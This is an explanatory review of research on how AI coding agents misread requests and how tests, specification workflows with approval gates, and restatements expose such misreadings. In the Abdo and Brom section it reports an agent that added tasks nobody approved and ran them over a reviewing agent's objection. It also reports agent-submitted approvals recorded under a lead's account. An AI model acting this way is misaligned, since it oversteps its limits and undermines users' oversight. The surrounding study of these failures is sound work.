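There were three tasks. One was the underscore function, with the wording made clearer. The second was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. The third was to find the largest product of neighbouring numbers in an increasing run. Each participant did all three, with a limit of 15 minutes per task, and used a different assistant for each:

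- The first assistant showed all five programs and no tests.
- The second showed two tests and asked whether each should pass, then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers.
- The third showed the inputs of the same two tests and asked the participant to supply the outputs, then removed programs in the same way.

Participants could run the programs but not edit them. After each task, they rated their mental effort, stress and similar strains on a standard questionnaire. These were the averages:

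| Assistant | Correct judgements of code | Cognitive load (0–100) | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 45.5 | 328 seconds |
| User says whether each test should pass | 84% | 28.0 | 284 seconds |
| User supplies each output | 64% | 29.5 | 254 seconds |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the improvement to 64% was not. Both kinds of test significantly reduced the reported load. The differences in time were not significant, so answering the tests didn't make the whole task noticeably longer.

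Supplying an output was harder than judging one. In one task, the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6 was 0, because the instructions said to start from 0. Everyone who was shown that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out said 3, presumably because they overlooked that instruction. In the underscore task, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone asked to judge them rejected them. But nobody in the missing-number task was shown the wrong answer 3, and Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might have accepted it.

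If a user answers wrongly, TiCoder discards every program that conflicts with the answer, including the correct one, and the user then has only incorrect programs to choose from. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a test they are unsure about.

The study provides more evidence about noticing and correcting a misreading than about exposing one. The researchers chose tests that would each catch one or two of the faulty programs and made sure that a correct program was among the five, neither of which is certain in ordinary use. Participants who answered the tests correctly had only three or four programs left to inspect, so even a random guess was more likely to be right. They also worked from someone else's description of the task, with an interviewer available to explain it, so the study doesn't show whether people can judge tests of their own half-formed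 wishes.

### How much do the answers improve the code?

To test TiCoder on hundreds of problems, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with a correct program that answered every question. They used short Python problems, 427 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. For each problem, a model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests. They measured pass@1, the share of problems for which the first program offered passes a set of hidden tests.

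The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 45.97 percentage points in pass@1 within five interactions, and the body gives 45.73. Both figures are for the version in which the user supplies the right output whenever a test is wrong. The detailed results don't support so large a gain. Averaged over all seven models and both sets of problems, the gain is about 33.5 points, or 26.3 points if the user only says yes or no.

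The gains were smaller for the better models, ranging from 16 to 22 points with corrected outputs for the two versions of GPT-4. All of the models date from 2022 and 2023, and some had very low initial scores. CodeGen-6B solved only 15% of the MBPP problems on its first try, so it had much more room to improve than a current model would.

Most of the benefit came from the first question. On MBPP, GPT-4-32k's score rose from 67.1% to 81.6% after one yes-or-no answer, and only to 83.7% after five. One well-chosen question may be worth asking a busy user even if a series of them is not.

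It also mattered that TiCoder ran the tests and discarded any program that failed an approved one, because a model can write code that doesn't match the examples in its instructions. When the researchers instead put all of MBPP's own tests into GPT-4-32k's instructions, the model reached 80.9%, slightly less than TiCoder with one answer. The difference was larger on HumanEval, where GPT-4-32k reached 70.4% and TiCoder reached 76.1%.

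Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that these results are an upper limit because the simulated user never made a mistake. Some of the gain may come from ranking rather than from the user's answers, because TiCoder also ranks programs by how many of the generated tests they pass, while the baseline is an average over unranked programs.

### From single functions to whole projects

A short function is an easy case because a model can write 100 versions with little compute, and a test fits on one line. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, acknowledges that sampling many candidates takes a lot of compute for large blocks of code or tasks that involve several functions. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) observes that research on clarification has mostly covered single functions and fixes to existing projects. It tests agents that build a whole project from scratch, where a missing requirement can affect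 the project's architecture or how other programs connect to it.

Some recent systems use tests without involving the user. *TDD-Agent* (2026) writes tests before the code, then revises both based on the results of running them. Because the agent is checking its own work, this may catch programming errors but is unlikely to catch a misreading of the user's request. *TiCoder* (2026), which is unrelated to the earlier system of the same name, uses tests to plan code for whole repositories.

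Fang and colleagues have come closest to using discriminating tests in real projects, with a CONTRA plugin for Claude Code. They tried it on 40 changes, each to a single function, in six Python projects. After the agent finishes, the plugin reviews its work and lists decisions that the request left open. Of 262 such decisions, the agent's own account omitted 116. With the plugin, the agent's final reports included an explanation of what was unspecified, what the agent had done and what it could have done instead for 46.3% of the decisions they mentioned, compared with 2.9% without it.

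In one demonstration, an agent was asked to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a library that fetches web pages. The agent made the library announce every format that another component could handle, not just Brotli. The plugin reported this and supplied a test on which the two versions differed. The run cost $0.70, and the report appeared about 130 seconds after the request.

The plugin reports only after the agent has changed the code, so it can't raise the catch rate. It may still help a developer undo a bad assumption early. However, a language model judged the reports and no developers took part, so the study can't show whether anyone would read the list or act on it.

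### Lahiri's case for intent formalization

Lahiri, a co-creator of TiCoder, sees its tests as the simplest form of intent formalization, the automatic translation of what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. He argues that intent formalization deserves as much attention as code generation. Agents now write code faster than people can review it, and many users accept it without looking, so the traditional safeguard of human review is disappearing. Meanwhile, language models can now draft specifications, and tools for checking them have matured.

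His main example resembles the shop's request. A user asks for a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, without any number that appeared more than once. Lahiri describes four kinds of specification that could settle the matter:

- **Tests** give the result for particular inputs. For this list, the result should be 1, 3, 4.
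- **Code contracts** are conditions that the program checks as it runs. One kind is a postcondition, which the output must satisfy for any valid input. Here, it could require the result to contain every number that appears exactly once in the original list, and no others.
- **Logical contracts** are conditions in a more expressive language, such as Dafny, that lets a tool prove that a program satisfies them for all possible inputs.
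- **Domain-specific languages** allow specifications so complete that a tool can generate a correct program from them. One system has produced programs for reading 20 standard network formats in this way.

A program can pass a test and still fail on other cases, because a test covers only one. A postcondition covers all cases, but the user has to understand a general rule instead of a single result. Lahiri proposes starting with tests of the most ambiguous points and adding more formal specifications where reliability matters most.

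A formal specification can still be wrong. An earlier study, *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024), reports that GPT-4 misread this same task when writing a specification in Dafny. The task was to remove every number that had a duplicate, but GPT-4's specification required one copy of each to remain. A tool could have proved that a program met this specification, and the user would still have received the wrong result. Lahiri accepts that only the user can finally say whether a specification is correct, and calls checking its correctness the central bottleneck.

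### How good is a specification?

Lahiri proposes two measures that a computer can calculate from a set of tests with known right answers. A specification is correct, or sound, if it accepts the right output in every test. Its completeness is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. To obtain wrong outputs, the computer alters the right ones, for instance by dropping an item from a list:

completeness = wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tried

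The criterion "no address appears twice" for the shop is correct, because the right result satisfies it. To estimate its completeness, take five wrong results:

| Wrong result | No address appears twice | Also: every old address still appears | Also: unsubscribed customers stay unsubscribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three records remain | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Only records 1 and 2 remain | rejects | rejects | rejects |
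| silva.a@y.org is missing | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| The table is empty | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| ana@x.org is still subscribed | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| **Completeness** | **0.4** | **0.8** | **1.0** |

Each column adds one criterion to those in the previous column. The first criterion alone rejects two of the five wrong results. The second brings the score to 0.8, and the third to 1.0.

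The score depends on which wrong results someone thinks to try. Without the last row, the first two criteria would score 4 out of 4, and nobody would learn that they allow the agent to lose the unsubscription. Completeness in this sense can therefore show that a specification is too weak, but not that it has no omissions. The measure also needs right answers, which have to come from the user when the request is new. The tests that a user approves in TiCoder could provide them.

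Lahiri applied the measures to MBPP specifications that other researchers had labelled by hand. His tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications, and its scores mostly agreed with the labels, but it also found mistakes the reviewers had missed. One specification, for a program that finds the elements two lists share, was labelled "strong" but scored only 0.6. It required every element in the result to be in both lists, but didn't require the result to include every shared element. If the lists shared 4 and 5, a result containing only 4 would satisfy it. These reviewers were experts, so an ordinary user could easily approve a specification with the same gap.

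### Who can judge a test?

A user can know the right result without being able to read the test. The shop's owner can say whether records 1 and 3 should both remain, but perhaps only if the agent asks in plain words instead of Python.

Programmers struggle to judge a test when its expected result is hard to work out. Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of a test whose expected result is the 100th prime number, which few people could calculate in a reasonable time. They also doubt that their approach would work for tests that need elaborate testing tools. Even a simple edge case can catch out an experienced programmer, as half of the participants wrongly gave 3 as the smallest missing number.

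The form of the question also matters. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding et al., 2026) presents Socrates, a system that asks multiple-choice questions about general behaviour instead of asking for the output in one concrete case. For a table with several rows per user, it might ask whether the result should have one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. Socrates groups the candidate programs by what they do in that situation and offers one option per group.

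Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to supply outputs. The difference was largest for tasks with photos, where students made many mistakes finding every relevant person or object. For tables, accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 93.8%, but the average time per question fell from 99 seconds to 61. The study compared multiple choice with supplying outputs, so it doesn't show that multiple choice is better than TiCoder's yes-or-no questions.

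In a separate test with a simulated user who was always right, Socrates found the intended program in all 157 tasks. But the researchers had ensured that the intended program was among the candidates, so the candidates could not all share the same misreading. One of their sample questions includes "None of the above" as an option. If the shop's agent offered that option, an owner could object even when every program was wrong, as long as the question covered what the programs got wrong.

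Everyone in these studies could program, so how well other users would do is unknown. Users will also be unable to answer some questions. The shop's owner may not know whether the two Ana Silvas are one person with two addresses. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that people may say "I don't know" or answer wrongly, but leave both out of their model for simplicity. In TiCoder, the owner could choose "undefined", and all eight programs would remain. That is safer than guessing, but the agent would still need a rule for customers it can't identify.

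## How do specification-first workflows get requirements approved?

An answer about two customers covers only similar cases. The shop's agent also needs rules for which record to keep, what to do about the mailing list and how to treat customers it can't identify. In a specification-first workflow, which developers usually call spec-driven development, the agent writes all these rules in a document for the user to approve. Some tools enforce this with an approval gate, which stops the agent until the user approves a document. Others rely on the user to stop and read it.

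Three of the most widely used tools are Amazon Web Services' Kiro, GitHub's Spec Kit, and Fission AI's OpenSpec. All three store specifications as text files alongside the code.

### Approving a feature in Kiro

Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, a page of its documentation updated in June 2026, describes these steps:

1. The user types a request. In Kiro's example, it is a short paragraph asking for a login system in which people can register, log in, reset a forgotten password and log out.
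2. Kiro drafts a requirements file. It contains user stories (short accounts of who wants to do what, and why), acceptance criteria, edge cases and errors.
3. The user checks the requirements, adds any missing cases and confirms them.
4. Kiro drafts a design file, which covers the program's components, its data, how it handles errors and how to test it. The user confirms that the design is feasible.
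5. Kiro drafts a list of tasks. The user can change their priority or mark some as optional.
6. The user starts the implementation, and Kiro carries out the tasks one at a time or all together.

The user approves each of the three documents before the next phase begins, according to Kiro's blog post *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*. If users edit the requirements after Kiro has written the design, they can have Kiro update the design and the tasks to match.

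Of the three gates, step 3 gives the shop's owner the best chance to catch the "same name" misreading, because the requirements there describe behaviour in ordinary language. By step 4 the mistake might be written as "group rows by the name column", which a programmer would understand but the owner might not. By step 5 it might be written only as "keep the newest row in each group", which doesn't mention names.

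### Requirements in EARS

Kiro words its requirements in EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), a set of sentence patterns that Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues presented at a conference in 2009. Kiro's *Feature Specs* gives this pattern:

```
WHEN [condition/event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behavior]
```

In Kiro's example, when a user submits a form with invalid data, the system shall display errors next to the relevant fields. An agent that took "duplicate" to mean "same name" might write this requirement for the shop:

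```
WHEN two customer records have the same name
THE SYSTEM SHALL keep the record with the latest purchase and delete the other
```

The misreading is now in the first line, where the owner can see it and object. The pattern helped because the agent had to fill in a condition. But it could also have filled it in like this:

```
WHEN the table contains duplicate customers
THE SYSTEM SHALL delete the duplicates
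```

This requirement also follows the pattern, but it is as ambiguous as the original request. Kiro's documentation calls EARS requirements unambiguous and testable, but that depends on what the writer puts in the brackets. A useful check is whether someone could tell if the condition holds just by looking at two records, which they could for "the same name" but not for "duplicate customers".

After the owner's correction, the specification might contain these two requirements:

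```
WHEN two customer records have the same email address, ignoring capitalization
THE SYSTEM SHALL merge them into one customer

WHEN any of the merged records is unsubscribed
THE SYSTEM SHALL leave the customer unsubscribed
```

The owner's objection to "the same name" would lead only to the first. The second corrects an omission, so either Kiro must include it among the edge cases or the owner must think of it during the review.

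An EARS requirement, like Lahiri's postconditions, is a general rule. An owner who reads "the same name" in one has to think of two different people called Ana Silva to see what is wrong with it. A Given-When-Then scenario about those two people supplies that example. A specification can contain both the rule and the scenario.

### Questions before the draft and checks after it

Kiro can also check the requirements for problems before it moves on to the design, if the user asks it to. According to Kiro's *Analyze Requirements*, the check looks for problems such as pairs of requirements that can't both be met and vague expressions like "large files" that different programmers would implement differently. Kiro's blog post *Requirements analysis* justifies the check partly by citing two studies from 2025. In one, by Larbi and colleagues, making clear requests ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory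 reduced the share of programs that passed their tests by 20–40%. In the other, Yang and colleagues found that models silently fill gaps in a request. Both studies support the view that vague requests cause wrong results, but neither shows that Kiro's check prevents them.

The check might well flag "duplicate customers" as vague, but it is less likely to flag "the same name", which is clear, consistent and testable even though it isn't what the owner meant. By drafting a precise rule, Kiro may remove the ambiguity that the check would have found, and then only the owner can notice the mistake.

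Kiro's faster option, Quick Spec, reverses the order by asking the user about scope, constraints and edge cases before generating the requirements, design and tasks, with no gates between them. The user then sees the task list and can review the documents or start the work. The questions might reveal the omission about the mailing list sooner than a draft would, if one of them covers it. But if Kiro doesn't detect that "duplicate" has several meanings, it won't ask which one the owner intends, and the owner will have no gate at which to discover its assumption.

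Kiro recommends Quick Spec for well-understood features where the user trusts its output. This advice is hard to apply when the agent may have misread the request, because users can't tell whether it has understood them. The shop's owner, for example, would probably say that deleting duplicate customers was well understood.

### Spec Kit and OpenSpec

In Spec Kit, the user types a high-level description, the agent drafts a specification from it, and the user reviews the draft, as Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro explain in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026). A plan and a list of tasks follow. The user starts each step, so they can read each document before continuing, but they can also continue without reading it.

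OpenSpec keeps two kinds of specification. A capability specification describes what one part of the system currently does. For each new request, the agent writes a change specification, along with a proposal, a design and a list of tasks. The change specification contains acceptance criteria written as WHEN/THEN scenarios. Once the change is complete, OpenSpec merges the change specification into the capability specification and archives the change. For the shop, the capability might be "customer records" and the change "merge duplicates".

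Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, compared the documentation of these tools and measured the specifications they produce in public projects:

| | Kiro | Spec Kit | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a new specification covers | One feature | One requested change | One requested change |
| Where the technical design belongs | Design file | Plan file | Design file |
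| Approval before the work | Between phases | The user starts each step | None required |
| Check of the finished work | Optional tests derived from the requirements | On request | On request |
| Median length of a specification | 877 words | 1,286 words | 334 words for an open change |

Of the three, only Kiro's standard workflow has approval gates. Two other tools in the comparison, Conductor and MoAI-ADK, also require the user to approve the specification. So a workflow can be called "spec-driven" even if nobody has approved the agent's interpretation.

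### How developers work with specifications

Agarwal and colleagues carried out the first broad study of how people use these tools. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such a tool, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also collected 470,795 specification files from public GitHub projects and studied a filtered sample of 266 repositories, each with at least ten stars and at least ten recorded changes to its specifications. OpenSpec accounts for 78.4% of the files in that sample, so the repository results mostly describe projects that use a tool without gates.

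Nearly all participants had an agent draft their specifications, while they supplied the intent and reviewed the result. A few wrote specifications themselves for the work they were least certain about. Twelve developed theirs by talking with the agent, for example by asking it to interview them, or by having it do research. Others started from documents that colleagues had written, or had the agent describe existing code.

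Participants also differed in where they checked the agent's work. Seven approved each phase of each change, sometimes after only skimming the document. Ten approved the specification and then let the agent work with little supervision until it finished. Three specified an entire system before writing any code, in some cases over months. If the ten who approved only once missed a misreading in the specification, no later approval step would catch it, though tests or a look at the result might.

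Most practitioners used specifications for only some of their work, and commonly skipped them for bug fixes, small tasks and one-off scripts. Skipping them saves effort, and a small task is quick to redo, but the size of a task is a poor guide to how much damage a misreading can do. Deleting duplicate customers is a one-off job for a short script, so many of these developers would have skipped the specification and deleted the second Ana Silva's record. Some participants decided by risk or uncertainty instead. One said that the consequences of failure determine how rigorous a specification needs to be. Under that rule, the shop's agent would at least write a specification before deleting anything.

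### What the specifications contain

Tool makers generally want a specification to state what to build and leave how to build it to the design or plan. But Agarwal and colleagues, who had a language model label 1,000 documents, estimated that 77.6% of the specifications in the sample contain implementation detail, and that in 58.2% it fills a section or more. Of the specifications with such detail, 75% name things like classes, functions, file paths or library versions.

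Some developers added implementation detail because they did not trust the agent to make a good choice, and others added facts the agent couldn't have known, such as how an internal system reports errors. But this detail gives users more text to read when they are checking whether the agent misunderstood the request, and much of it is meaningless to someone who doesn't program. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools show the sections on what to build before the other sections. They also expect a specification that names parts of the code to go out of date sooner, because those names can change while the intended behaviour stays the same, but they did not measure this.

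The repositories contain little discussion of the specifications. Of the files with a recorded history, 98.3% have a single author. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 comments attached to specifications, and 210 of the 266 repositories had no such comments. Users may still have approved the documents without leaving a record of it. A user who reads a draft in Kiro, asks for three corrections and confirms the result may leave only one recorded version, under one name. But the figures suggest that a second person rarely checks a specification in public, so usually one user has to catch any misreading.

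Nine of the 21 participants said that working on a specification had clarified what they wanted or shown them what they had left undecided. One reads each draft asking, "is that what I want?", which is the question users are supposed to ask at an approval gate. But the interviews can't show how often the answer was no, or how many misreadings the participants approved without noticing.

### When students had agents write the specifications

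Users can also delegate so much of the specification that it contains little of their own intent. Pinto and colleagues studied 18 pairs of students in a university course on AI-assisted software development. Each pair had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents, and had to write a specification of each part before the code. The students submitted 277 specifications. Agents had committed 191 of them (69%) to the project's history. The students declared only three as handwritten and gave no origin for the other 83.

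Some of the requests behind these documents were very short. The researchers found 27 prompts that asked an agent to write a specification, and the median prompt was 120 words long. The shortest was "you can write the spec", and another asked in 66 words for a specification of every part of an application. The agent may have had earlier messages to work from, but where it didn't, it had to guess most of the requirements.

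The agents' specifications nevertheless looked better. Of those that agents committed, 91% had acceptance criteria, and the median length was 677 words. For specifications with no declared origin, the figures were 73% and 197 words. A teacher or manager who checked only for acceptance criteria would have preferred the agents' specifications without learning whether the criteria were what the students wanted.

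Of the 33 students who answered a survey, 48% agreed that the specification described the system they wanted, and 33% agreed that it was truly theirs. The survey asked about each project as a whole, so these figures don't measure what share of specifications contained a misreading. Students could also have disagreed because the project had gone badly under the deadline. Students' sense of owning the specification and application had no clear relationship to the share of specifications that agents had committed, but with 18 teams the study could easily have missed one.

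The assignment was unusual, which limits how far the results apply to ordinary users. Its size target encouraged students to produce code rather than think about requirements. Three teams reached the target, all with generated code that their applications never used, and one of them rewrote its history to make its specifications look older than they were. The rules also controlled only when a specification had to exist and did not require students to approve each one, so the study shows what can happen when a workflow has specifications but no approval step.

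### When the agent decides what counts as approval

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined a workflow with many gates that they designed for Claude Code. They used it for nine features in seven projects. Some of these produced software, and others produced books, research material or the paper itself.

The agent first interviews the user, asking one question per message and recording each decision along with the alternatives the user rejected. It then writes a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. A second agent reviews each document against a fixed list of defects, and the main agent corrects the most serious problems before showing the document to the user. The user must approve each document in words before the next stage begins.

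The reviewer reported at least one such problem in the first version of 15 of 20 documents, including all four specifications. Subjective acceptance criteria, missing decisions from the interview, and added decisions that didn't come from the interview were among the most common problems in specifications. The last two are close to misreadings and omissions, since the agent has lost or invented something the user should have settled. But the reviewer compares a specification with the record of the interview, so if "same name" was already in the record, a specification with the same wording would pass. Nobody checked how many of the reviewer's findings were right.

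Almost all of the controls were instructions to the model, including the rule that it must wait for approval. In one project, this led the agent to misread an approval. It had asked whether to keep the original figures in a book chapter or replace them with openly licensed ones. The users replied with a request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to a list the users had already approved. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The main agent edited them and sent them out for execution within two minutes, without asking the users. The users discovered the replacement afterwards and ordered the agent to reverse it.

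This kind of gate depends on the agent interpreting the user's reply correctly. For the shop, suppose the agent asks, "Shall I match customers by name or by address?" and the owner answers, "Yes, please clean them up." A careful agent would ask again, but one inclined to continue may pick an interpretation and proceed. A button that approves a specific version of a document avoids this problem because the agent has no reply to interpret. It would also help if the software refused to run any task the user hadn't approved, which Abdo and Brom suggest but did not test.

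A recorded approval doesn't guarantee that a person gave it. Abdo and Brom cite Manji's (2026) study of a financial technology startup where reviewers had to approve code before it entered the main version. After the rule took effect, the only approval on 71 of 263 approved changes was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. This rule applied to code that was already written, but a rule requiring approval of a specification could fail in the same way.

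People may refuse more requirements when they have to decide on each one separately. At the end of a feature, the agent proposes lessons to save for later work. In one project it presented eight proposals one by one, and the users approved three and refused five. In another, the users approved all of the proposals at once. The proposals differed, so this may be a coincidence, but it would be worth testing.

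Abdo and Brom didn't compare their workflow with one without gates, so they can't say how many misreadings the gates prevented. They also designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code did much of the analysis. The figures case is still good evidence that an approval gate can fail in this way, because one example is enough to show that, but it can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

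### What the outcome studies measure

Eighteen of the 21 people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said specifications made agents more reliable. They described less debugging and rework, and longer tasks with less supervision. But models had improved over the same period, and the participants could not separate the two effects. One attributed the improvement largely to the models, and another thought direct prompting worked much better than detailed plans.

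Some studies look at results instead of opinions. In a working paper, Hill (2026) examined whether spec-driven development reduces defects, using 88,052 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 119 open-source repositories. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identified spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document or structured requirements in the description. These signs show that somebody wrote something down, but not that an agent stated its interpretation or that a user approved it. Defect counts also mix misreadings with ordinary programming errors, and may leave out misreadings that nobody reported as bugs.

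Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) evaluated Spec Kit Agents on 32 features. Their system extends Spec Kit with steps that inspect the project without changing it and steps that validate the agent's work at each stage. These steps might reveal that a plan refers to a file that doesn't exist, but not what the shop's owner means by a duplicate, unless the answer is somewhere in the project. Better code would therefore be evidence that the agents were better informed, and only indirect evidence that they misread requests less often.

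Abdo and Brom also describe a case study by Abenhaim (2026), in which an agent changed a program of more than 700,000 lines. The agent refined its specification in 14 rounds against the existing code, then checked the new code against the finished specification. It found and fixed 201 defects before a person ran the program. This suggests that a detailed specification can help an agent find its own errors, though we can't tell from a single case how many it would have found without one. The checks would not have caught a misreading in the specification, because they used the specification as the standard.

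One team on Reddit compared spec-driven work with direct prompting for several months and concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". The specifications also took more time and tokens. The comparison was informal and concerned code quality. Experienced developers who write clear requests for their own projects may have few misreadings for a specification to prevent.

### Does the benefit come from the document or from the thinking?

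Agarwal and colleagues suggest that specifications may help mainly by making developers work out their goals before they delegate, and less by giving the agent a document. If so, other kinds of planning should work just as well, including the planning modes that many coding agents already have. This would fit what some participants said about specifications clarifying their intent. It would also suggest that a student who types "you can write the spec" and doesn't read the result misses most of the benefit, however thorough the document is.

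The benefit may instead come mostly from having a written document. Agents lose track of earlier conversations, and several tool makers valued specifications because an agent could return to them instead of starting from nothing. Both explanations could be partly right.

To separate them, Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment with three conditions, using the same tasks and several versions of the models:

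1. The user writes a specification, and the agent receives it.
2. The user writes a specification, but the agent doesn't receive it.
3. The user doesn't write a specification.

Suppose the agent produces the right result in 80% of tasks in condition 1, 75% in condition 2 and 60% in condition 3 (the numbers are invented). Writing the specification would then account for 15 points of the improvement, since users in condition 2 gave better instructions after thinking the task through. Giving the agent the document would account for the other 5. If the result for condition 2 were instead 62%, giving the agent the document would account for most of the improvement.

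The experiment can't show whether approval gates catch misreadings without a fourth condition, in which the agent drafts the specification and the user only approves it. Most people use these tools that way. Approving a draft may require much less thought than writing one, but the user can see from a draft how the agent has understood the request, which they can't see from a specification they wrote themselves.

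The other addition is a record of what each user meant. Before the agent drafts anything, the researchers could ask users to decide a few cases privately, such as whether two customers with the same name but different addresses are duplicates. Comparing those decisions with both the approved specification and the finished program would distinguish two failures that look the same when only the program is tested. If the specification contradicted a decision, the user had approved a misreading. If only the program contradicted it, the agent had failed to follow a correct specification.

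## When does restating a request expose a misunderstanding?

A specification can run to hundreds of words, but a restatement, the agent's own account of the request, can be a single sentence. How much the sentence reveals depends on whether the agent draws it from the request, from its interpretation or from its plan. For the duplicate customers, it might take any of these forms:

| Form | What the agent tells the shop's owner |
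|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the request | "I will remove customers who appear twice." |
| Interpretation with its assumptions | "I take records with the same name to be one customer, and I will keep the one with the latest purchase." |
| Preview of the action | "I will delete records 2 and 3 because they share a name with record 1." |

Restating "duplicate" customers as customers who "appear twice" doesn't expose a misreading, because the two phrases are equally ambiguous. An owner would say yes whether they meant "same address" or "same name", so the agent still wouldn't know which customers to delete.

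The interpretation states the misreading, but the owner still has to think of a case where it goes wrong, as with a rule in a specification. The preview shows that case, so the owner only has to know that record 3 belongs to somebody else.

A preview can also reveal the omission about the mailing list, which neither of the other two sentences mentions, but only if the agent prints the full rows instead of just their numbers.

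To write a preview, the agent has to read the table and work out what it would do, without changing anything. If the table is large, it also has to choose which changes to show. Suppose it plans to delete 400 records, of which 20 belong to people who share a name with another customer. A random sample of ten deletions would include at least one of those 20 only about 40% of the time. If the agent instead listed deletions where the addresses differ, the owner would see the problem at once, but an agent that hadn't considered addresses would have no reason to choose that list.

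### What read-back can confirm

In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan describe how people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other. After one person speaks, the other gives evidence of understanding, such as a nod, a relevant reply or a repetition. They need only enough evidence for their current purpose. A nod may be enough in small talk, but people often repeat a telephone number digit by digit.

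An agent can repeat "delete duplicate customers" perfectly and still mean something different from what the user meant, so repetition is a poor check on that request. It works well for a telephone number, where only the digits matter.

Hospitals and air traffic control require people to repeat certain messages back to the sender, a practice called read-back. A nurse who takes a critical test result by telephone repeats it to the laboratory, and a pilot repeats a controller's clearance. The sender listens for differences and corrects them. *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) found errors in 29 of 822 calls from laboratories (3.5%) when read-back was requested. A controller can fail to notice a wrong read-back, so the error is exposed but nobody corrects it.

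Most of these errors are failures to pass on a message accurately. A nurse's read-back won't reveal that the laboratory tested the wrong patient's blood, because it will still match the report. An AI agent doesn't mishear typed words, so it has little need for this kind of check. We therefore can't use the 3.5% figure to estimate how many misreadings a restatement would catch.

### Turning code back into plain language

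An agent that has already written its code can base the restatement on that instead of on the request. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, built a spreadsheet assistant that does this:

1. The user types a request about a table.
2. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, produces a Python program, which the user never sees.
3. The assistant runs the program and shows the result.
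4. A separate tool analyses the program and translates it into steps in plain English.
5. The user can edit the steps and submit them as a new request.

One participant asked how many Super Bowls the city of New Orleans had won, but the program counted the games played there. Its steps, translated back into plain language, were to select the rows where "Host City" is New Orleans, select the "Winner" column, and count. The participant changed the first step to select rows where the winner was the New Orleans Saints. A paraphrase such as "I will count New Orleans's Super Bowl wins" would have hidden the mistake, and the wrong total might have looked plausible.

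The steps exposed the misreading even though the model had not flagged "won" as a possible problem. The translation tool describes every part of a program, so it doesn't have to identify the doubtful ones. For the shop, it would produce a step about grouping records by name, even if the agent had never considered another way to match customers. But it would produce no step about unsubscriptions, because the program ignores them.

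To test the translations, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues gave the steps back to Codex and compared the new program's output with the original's. The outputs matched about 85% of the time, both for 126 queries based on questions from a programming forum and for 191 that participants had entered. This measures how consistently Codex interprets the steps, but a person might interpret them differently. The researchers often had to compromise on wording. For example, Codex responded well to "string", the programmers' term for text, but they chose "text" because ordinary users would understand it.

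In the trial, 12 people used this assistant and 12 used a version that coached them to write better requests, for instance by breaking the task into steps and specifying the kind of result they expected. Everyone solved all three tasks. The group with translated steps took 32 minutes 38 seconds on average and the other group took 27 minutes 51 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The groups also didn't differ significantly in the number of requests they made or the workload they reported. Judging by interviews and comments made while working, people with the translated steps seemed to have a better idea of what the assistant could do and how to correct it.

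The trial compared two kinds of help, so it can't show how either compares with no help. Because everybody eventually succeeded, it also couldn't have shown a difference in how many misreadings went unnoticed. The steps appeared only after the program had run. That does little harm when the program adds a column to a spreadsheet, but an agent about to delete customer records would have to show the steps first.

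### Do explanations help people check database queries?

Researchers have also tested explanations of database queries, short programs that look up or combine records. Most people who need an answer from a database can't read the query, which is usually written in SQL.

*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* reports a largely negative result. In this 2024 study, 26 participants repaired queries that AI models had got wrong. Depending on the task, they edited the query directly or had one of three aids:

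| Aid | Queries repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct editing) | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Explanation of each step, with intermediate results | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Dialogue with a chatbot | 53% | 129 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.82 for the share repaired and 0.52 for the time). Thirteen of the 26 participants still ranked the step-by-step explanation most useful, and none ranked it last. Most found it effective for locating errors, but half thought it did not help fix them. Its menus only let them replace one name with another, so they had to add or reorganise parts of a query by hand.

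A restatement mainly has to help a user notice an error, since the agent can do the repair. The study counted only finished repairs, so it may have missed the benefit that matters most here. But every query in the study was wrong, so participants were always looking for an error that existed, while the shop's owner doesn't know whether there is one. The comparison between the aids was also not fully randomized, because the researchers counted a task as direct editing if the participant ignored the aid.

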